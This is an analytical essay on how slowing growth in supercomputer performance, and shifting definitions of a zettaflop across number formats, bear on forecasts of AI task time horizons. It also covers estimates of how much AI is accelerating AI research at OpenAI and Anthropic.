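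Su's arithmetic is sound, but growth has fallen well behind both trends. If they had held, a machine would have reached almost 12 exaflops by June 2026, and efficiency would have reached about 190 gigaflops per watt. LineShine reaches 2.2 exaflops, and no exascale machine exceeds 63 gigaflops per watt.

In *Zetta-what and Zetta-how*, Kaplan (2025) is more cautious and expects a 64-bit zettaflop to take at least 15 years unless some new technology breaks the trend. Kaplan is an engineer at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built Frontier and El Capitan.

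| Forecast | Zettaflop | Power | Growth per year now needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, 2021–2022 | 2027–2028 | – | about 21-fold until mid-2028 |
| Intel, later in 2022 | 2032 | 50–100 MW | 177% |
| Chinese team, 2018 | 2035 | 100 MW | 97% |
| AMD, 2023 | about 2035 | 500 MW | 97% |
| *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, 2023 | 2037 | 200 MW | 74% |
| Kaplan, 2025 | 2040 or later | – | 55% at most |

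The last column starts from LineShine and assumes that the predicted machine arrives in the middle of the stated year. Only Kaplan's forecast is compatible with growth of 40 percent a year, because it sets no latest date.

### Checking a forecast step by step

*Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* breaks down the gain needed to meet Intel's later claim of a zettaflop in 2032 at no more than 100 megawatts. Frontier had a theoretical peak of about 1.7 exaflops in 2022 and drew 21.1 megawatts. A peak of one zettaflop is about 590 times as high. Raising the power to 100 megawatts would provide a factor of 4.7, so efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 125.

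The article splits this increase into three factors of five. The first comes from the industry roadmap, which projects that power density will improve 4.27-fold by 2034. The second is more transistors per chip, and the third is more nodes. Only the first saves energy. The extra transistors and nodes need more electricity, so power rises 25-fold, from 100 megawatts to 2.5 gigawatts.

Two of the simplifications make the power estimate too low. Using the roadmap's own figure of 4.27 instead of 5 raises it to 2.9 gigawatts. The calculation also uses theoretical peak performance, although the article defines a zettaflop by the Linpack score, and Frontier reached 65 percent of its peak on Linpack in 2022. Correcting for both raises the estimate to about 4.5 gigawatts, which strengthens the conclusion that Intel's target was unrealistic.

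The article's own forecast is harder to justify. A zettaflop at 200 megawatts means 5,000 gigaflops per watt, 96 times Frontier's efficiency at its debut. Reaching that efficiency by 2037 would have required gains of 36 percent a year from 2022. The article supports this with a chart that extends past gains to 2038, but it doesn't name the technologies that would deliver the future gains. JUPITER, the most efficient exascale machine, is only 21 percent more efficient than Frontier was at its debut.

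The article forecasts that a scientific program will sustain a zettaflop in 2038, a year after Linpack does. This is plausible for the best programs, since Gordon Bell Prize winners have run at about half the top Linpack score. HPCG runs on LineShine at only 1 percent of its Linpack speed. If performance grows 40 percent a year, a program like HPCG would reach a zettaflop almost 14 years after Linpack.

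The forecast for low-precision arithmetic was 10^21 operations per second in 2032 at 50 megawatts. The same method gives roughly this result. Multiplying Frontier's peak of 80 gigaflops per watt by 5 for better manufacturing and by 40 for 3-bit arithmetic gives 16,000 gigaflops per watt, so the machine would draw about 63 megawatts. The predicted date was too late, because companies were already selling such machines in 2024.

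### Zettaflops for sale

In September 2024 Oracle began taking orders for what it called the first zettascale cloud computing cluster, with up to 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a peak performance of 2.4 zettaflops (Oracle, 2024). Oracle did not state the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Oracle team up for Zettascale cluster* lists the operations as 4-bit or 8-bit, but a short calculation shows they must be 4-bit.

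The claimed total comes to 18.3 petaflops per chip. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 2.25 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The speed doubles each time the number length halves, so 4-bit arithmetic gives 9 petaflops. The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity. If two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them, but the peak figure still includes the skipped operations. With 8-bit numbers, the cluster would reach only 1.2 zettaflops, even with the skipped operations included.

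Oracle also counts different operations for different chips within the same announcement. It rates a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips at 65 exaflops, or 4 petaflops per chip, which matches 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Blackwell therefore appears to be 4.6 times as fast as the H100, but it is only 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The other factor of two comes from counting operations on shorter numbers for Blackwell.

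By Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell chip of this generation does about 40 teraflops in double precision, so the whole cluster would peak at about 5 exaflops. The two counts differ by a factor of about 450, almost exactly the factor separating LineShine from a zettaflop. Changing the number format therefore raises the count as much as 18 years of growth at 40 percent a year would.

A year later Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a cluster planned for the second half of 2026 with up to 800,000 chips and a peak of 16 zettaflops. That is 20 petaflops per chip, which TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* matches to Nvidia's GB300. Nvidia removed most of the double-precision hardware from this generation and rates each chip at little more than one teraflop in that format. If Oracle uses these chips, the cluster would peak at about one exaflop in double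 precision, less than half of LineShine's Linpack score.

At the B200's 16-bit speed without sparsity, 800,000 chips would still perform 1.8 × 10^21 operations per second. A complete Zettascale10 would therefore exceed one zettaflop in a format that companies use to train AI models.

### Japan's next machine

RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, uses both kinds of count for FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer it plans to start running around 2030. RIKEN (2025) expects it to become the first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer for scientific computing, but the minimum target is 600 exaflops, or 0.6 zettaflops, even in sparse 8-bit arithmetic. ITdaily's *FugakuNext Becomes First (not Really) Zetta Scale Supercomputer in the World* advised readers to be skeptical of the claim.

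Matsuoka (2025), in *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum*, lists targets for each format:

| Format | Target, exaflops |
| --- | --- |
| 64-bit | at least 3 |
| 16-bit | at least 150 |
| 8-bit | at least 300 |
| 8-bit, sparse | at least 600 |

RIKEN's minimum target in double precision is about 10 percent above LineShine's peak and 0.3 percent of a zettaflop. The machine has to stay below 40 megawatts, and at that limit the minimum target equals 75 gigaflops per watt. El Capitan's peak efficiency is already 95 gigaflops per watt. RIKEN may well exceed its minimum, but it is evidently not planning for large gains in double-precision efficiency by 2030.

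RIKEN wants FugakuNEXT to run scientific programs up to 100 times as fast as Fugaku. Between the earlier K computer and Fugaku, hardware contributed a speedup of about 40-fold and better programs contributed threefold. For FugakuNEXT, RIKEN expects a little over fivefold from hardware and 10- to 20-fold from software, lower-precision numbers and AI models that replace parts of a simulation. It attributes this shift to the slowdown in chip manufacturing. The plan fits the argument that growth continues because new sources of improvement replace those that slow down, but most of the new gain would not show up in FLOP/s.

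RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) promises only a 5- to 10-fold gain for existing programs. For AI, it distinguishes a zetta-scale peak from performance of 50 exaflops or more in actual execution.

Matsuoka is also the lead author of the 2023 article, in which "zettascale" refers only to a scientific program that sustains a zettaflop in double precision. In his 2025 slides, he promises "effective zettascale" by 2029 or 2030. A program running at 100 times Fugaku's Linpack score would reach the equivalent of 44 exaflops.

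### When short numbers are good enough

A standard 16-bit floating-point number has about three reliable decimal digits. A program that counts up by ones in this format gets stuck at 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and the sum rounds back down. A simulation that adds millions of small contributions can fail in the same way without warning. The usual remedy, which some particle simulations use, is to keep the individual values in short numbers and the sum in a longer one.

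AI models can tolerate numbers stored in few bits unusually well, depending on the format. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* reports that large models trained with the first 16-bit format often failed to converge. A second 16-bit format worked better because it used more of its bits for the range of values and fewer for precision.

The mixed-precision version of Linpack, HPL-MxP, accepts short numbers only if they lead to an accurate answer. It works as follows:

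1. The machine solves the equations Ax = b mostly in short numbers and gets a rough solution x.
2. It calculates the remaining error, b − Ax, in longer numbers.
3. It solves for a correction, adds it to x, and repeats until x is accurate to double precision.

With ten million equations, the first step takes about 7 × 10^20 operations and each correction about 4 × 10^14, less than a millionth as many, so the corrections add very little work. The score is the operation count of ordinary Linpack divided by the running time, so the machine is credited with the double-precision work it has replaced. A peak figure such as Oracle's instead counts each low-precision operation as a full operation.

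LineShine scores 7.92 exaflops on this test, 3.6 times its ordinary result. TOP500 attributes the modest gain to LineShine's lack of accelerators. Kaplan projects an "effective" zettaflop by 2032, based on the trend in the top scores. Reaching it from El Capitan's score, which is about twice LineShine's, would take six doublings in six years.

Whether the method works depends on the equations' condition number, which measures how strongly they can magnify small errors. If it is 100, each correction in 16-bit arithmetic reduces the error about 20-fold, so reaching 16 digits of accuracy takes about 12 corrections. Above roughly 2,000, the simple method stops converging. The test uses an easy set of equations, but condition numbers in engineering can run into the millions, so programs may need numbers with more bits or a more elaborate method.

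Another approach, the Ozaki scheme, represents each long number as several short ones. The 53 significant bits of a double-precision number fit into eight slices of 7 bits. To multiply two such numbers, the scheme multiplies their slices in pairs, and 36 of the 64 pairs are enough for nearly full accuracy. The scheme is therefore faster only if an 8-bit unit is more than 36 times as fast as a 64-bit one. On FugakuNEXT the ratio would be 100, so its 300 exaflops of 8-bit integer arithmetic could provide the equivalent of about 8 exaflops of double precision, compared with 3 from its 64-bit units. None of this gain would count under the TOP500's rules. Newer versions of the scheme need fewer multiplications.

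Kaplan concludes that many sciences don't need full 64-bit precision but some need at least that much, and that researchers have to test each field and method separately. Even 64-bit precision is an approximation, and dividing the atmosphere into grid cells often introduces much larger errors than rounding does.

### A moved milestone or a better measure

There is a strong case that the industry has redefined the milestone. In 2022 Intel and its critics agreed that a zettaflop meant 64-bit arithmetic. Two years later Oracle used the word for 4-bit operations, which a reader could easily have mistaken for the next step after Frontier. Nobody revised the earlier milestones to count lower-precision operations. Summit had a 16-bit peak of 3.5 exaflops in 2018, four years before Frontier was credited as the first machine to reach an exaflop.

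The opposite view is that most buyers of large machines no longer need double precision. AI companies train their models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and they now buy far more chips than scientists do. A test that counts only double-precision operations would miss most of the growth in computing. Official definitions also changed before the AI boom. The Next Platform reported that in 2017 the US Department of Energy defined an exascale machine as one that ran real applications 50 times as fast as its 20-petaflop machines of 2012, regardless of its double-precision peak. The change caused little confusion because Frontier also reached an exaflop on Linpack.

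Both sides can be right if each series uses only one kind of count. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, performance rises from Summit's 3.5 exaflops to 1.8 zettaflops for a complete Zettascale10, a factor of about 520 in eight and a half years, or 109 percent a year. Growth on this measure has not slowed. But a factor of 29 comes from using more chips, and power rises from 13 megawatts to more than a gigawatt. This growth therefore depends heavily on spending and electricity use, which cannot keep increasing at this pace. Growth in the double-precision series has slowed to about 40 percent a year. Comparing the exaflop of 2022 with Oracle's zettaflops mixes the two series and produces an acceleration that appears in neither.

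Even a consistent way of counting operations fails when an AI model replaces a simulation. Kaplan gives the example of forecasting fog over 50 square kilometres, which takes about 500 billion operations by simulation and 200 million with a trained model. The machine performs 2,500 times fewer operations with the model, but if one counts the operations replaced, as HPL-MxP does, the same hardware is rated 2,500 times as fast. Kaplan suggests measuring useful results per hour or per unit of energy instead, but notes that a weather forecast and an aircraft engine design are hard to compare on one scale.

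## What slower growth in computing would do to AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as early forecasts of the exaflop did. If AI progress depends on computing power, a lasting slowdown in computing would make that line less steep and delay later milestones. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the delay using the best-known trend in AI capabilities, the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

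### The time horizon

METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

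OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with more long tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

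| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Years per thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3× | 5.8 |
| January 2026, for the years since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9× | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | 3.0 |

A thousandfold increase would take the horizon from two hours to 2,000, roughly a working year.

### From computing power to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues connect the time horizon to compute, the number of operations a company spends on developing AI. Their argument has five steps:

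1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C. C is the compute used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the operations, A has doubled.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute of their own, E. Ideas may also get harder to find as A rises. Together this gives dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, the same form as the model of chip research, with experiments in place of researchers.
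3. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if each 1 percent increase in effective compute raised the time horizon by a fixed percentage, γ. So Y is proportional to (AC)^γ.
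5. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, then

growth of Y = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with both growth rates measured in logarithms. Since γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A doubling would then take 14 months instead of seven.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much compute for both training and experiments eventually raises the time horizon 7.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for ten times as much training compute without better algorithms.

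A company can postpone the effect by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI expected that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years after growth in total compute slows, but the gain is one-time. If training's share rose from 10 to 50 percent, training compute would rise fivefold and compute for experiments would fall by 44 percent. In the model, the net gain in effective compute is eventually about 2.9-fold.

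### A test on two families of models

If the algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for every size of model in its family. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

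They fitted one slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation within those combinations (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised R² to 0.949.

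The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but 30 points from two families are much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a constant slope. In data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth after 2023 may come from models moving through this easier range. That cannot explain the growth since GPT-5, because GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes.

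The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows. The test doesn't check this either, because the algorithms hardly vary within each family.

### Why distant milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

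A simplified example shows why the delays differ. Suppose the 50 percent horizon starts at 2.5 hours and doubles every seven months, and the growth rate halves after 21 months. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter, and in this example it is one-eighth as long.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Old trend | With the slowdown | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week of work, 50% reliability | 4 | 28 months | 35 months | 7 months |
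| One month (four weeks), 50% | 6 | 42 months | 63 months | 21 months |
| One month, 80% | 9 | 63 months | 105 months | 42 months |
| One year (48 weeks), 50% | 9.6 | 67 months | 113 months | 46 months |

For all four milestones, the first three doublings happen at the old speed. Each later doubling takes twice as long, so the delay equals the time that remained on the old trend when the slowdown began. Requiring high reliability lengthens the delay, as does a longer task, because both leave more doublings for the slow period.

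The published delays are longer because OpenAI's projected slowdown is more severe. Moving a milestone from 2029 to 2033 implies that the time horizon grows at very roughly a quarter of its old rate after 2028. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest, the delays would be even longer. The forecast delay for one-week tasks would rise from two years to seven.

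### Whether better algorithms can replace hardware

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Suppose that training compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold, which halves its growth rate in logarithms. The effect on the time horizon then depends on the algorithms:

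| Case | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3.5× | 14× | 7 months |
| Algorithms slow down with compute | 2× | 1.9× | 3.7× | 14 months |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 2× | 3.5× | 7× | 9 months |
| Algorithms speed up | 2× | 7× | 14× | 7 months |

In the paper's model, algorithmic progress always slows when compute growth slows, because experiments are its only input. The model explicitly rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

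AI systems that do research could increase labour much faster than hiring does. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. When compute slows from fourfold to twofold growth, the yearly rise in the logarithm of effective compute falls by

0.693 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) = 0.91

Each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of labour adds 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64. Making up the loss therefore takes extra growth of 0.91 / 0.64 = 1.43 a year in that logarithm, so AI would have to multiply research labour by 4.2 every year, on top of hiring. A one-time tenfold gain in labour would offset the slowdown for only about 19 months.

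The usual objection is that labour can't replace experiments to this extent. Each new idea needs testing, and tests at a realistic scale need chips. If every idea took a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were busy. Other steps in research can also become bottlenecks, which is why METR's Thomas Kwa distinguishes faster coding from faster research. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output.

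### AI's share of research in 2026

The strongest evidence against a tight compute bottleneck comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

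Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour the doubled pace of AI progress requires. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so doubling its growth rate requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Ideas also get harder to find sooner when research speeds up, which raises the required increase in labour to about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

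The result depends on the weights. With Whitfill and colleagues' weight of 0.67 for labour, the 4- to 9-fold range shrinks to roughly 3- to 5-fold. But both ranges contradict the assumption that only experimental compute matters.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a twofold speed-up rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view but not bottlenecks that appear later. Some new algorithms may work only at larger training scales, so slower hardware progress could also slow algorithmic progress. Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly during the period METR studied, so its experience doesn't show that AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

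OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI also reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. More experiments need more compute, so AI labour may make chips scarcer. The agents' abilities are also uneven. They complete 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running AI models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

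AI labour is also getting much cheaper. In an Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year. If that improvement lowers the cost by the same factor, the remaining factor of 8.7 comes from other causes, including better algorithms and probably lower profit margins. In principle, a company could then run 8.7 times as many AI workers of a given ability each year on the same chips.

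That is twice the extra 4.2-fold growth in labour needed in the example, but the comparison is generous. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and two years later the price is falling only 4.7-fold a year. As Cotra points out, ten times as many workers get less than ten times as much done. The study also measures only the cost of running models, so it doesn't show that training a new model or testing an algorithm has become cheaper at the same rate.

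### The forecast and what has happened since

At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have reached a 40-hour working week around January 2028. If the reported working week refers to 50 percent reliability, the leading models got there by November 2026, more than a year earlier. Cotra had also expected slower growth. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median forecast in January 2026 was 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026). By February the best estimate was already about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

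This tests whether the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, but it does not directly test the predicted delay, because the forecast has compute growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. The horizon's growth rate has almost doubled, so compute growth should have almost doubled too. OpenAI's spending on compute now grows about threefold a year, and chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so its compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, its compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Measured in logarithms, the growth rate of compute has risen by only about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the spending figures include the cost of serving customers, but compute alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration.

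Another explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatically checked results. Companies could increase the compute for this training very quickly while it was a small part of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, therefore forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share. The November figures don't show this slowdown yet.

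The faster start makes the forecast of one-month tasks in 2033 look much too late. Going from one week to four takes two doublings:

| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month tasks at 50% reliability |
| --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | mid-2027 |
| 7 months | early 2028 |
| 14 months | early 2029 |

Even if growth immediately fell to half its original rate, AI would complete one-month tasks about four years earlier than in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast. Those tasks would be delayed until mid-2033 only if each doubling of the time horizon took more than three years. Slower growth in compute could still delay longer tasks by many years, since the time horizon would have to double several more times to reach them.

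METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to score, and AI models perform much worse on ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps fell to 33-fold and 41-fold.

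Closing a 133-fold gap would take about seven doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every seven months, that would take four years, the same delay that Whitfill and colleagues predicted for one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability. If they doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about two years, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.
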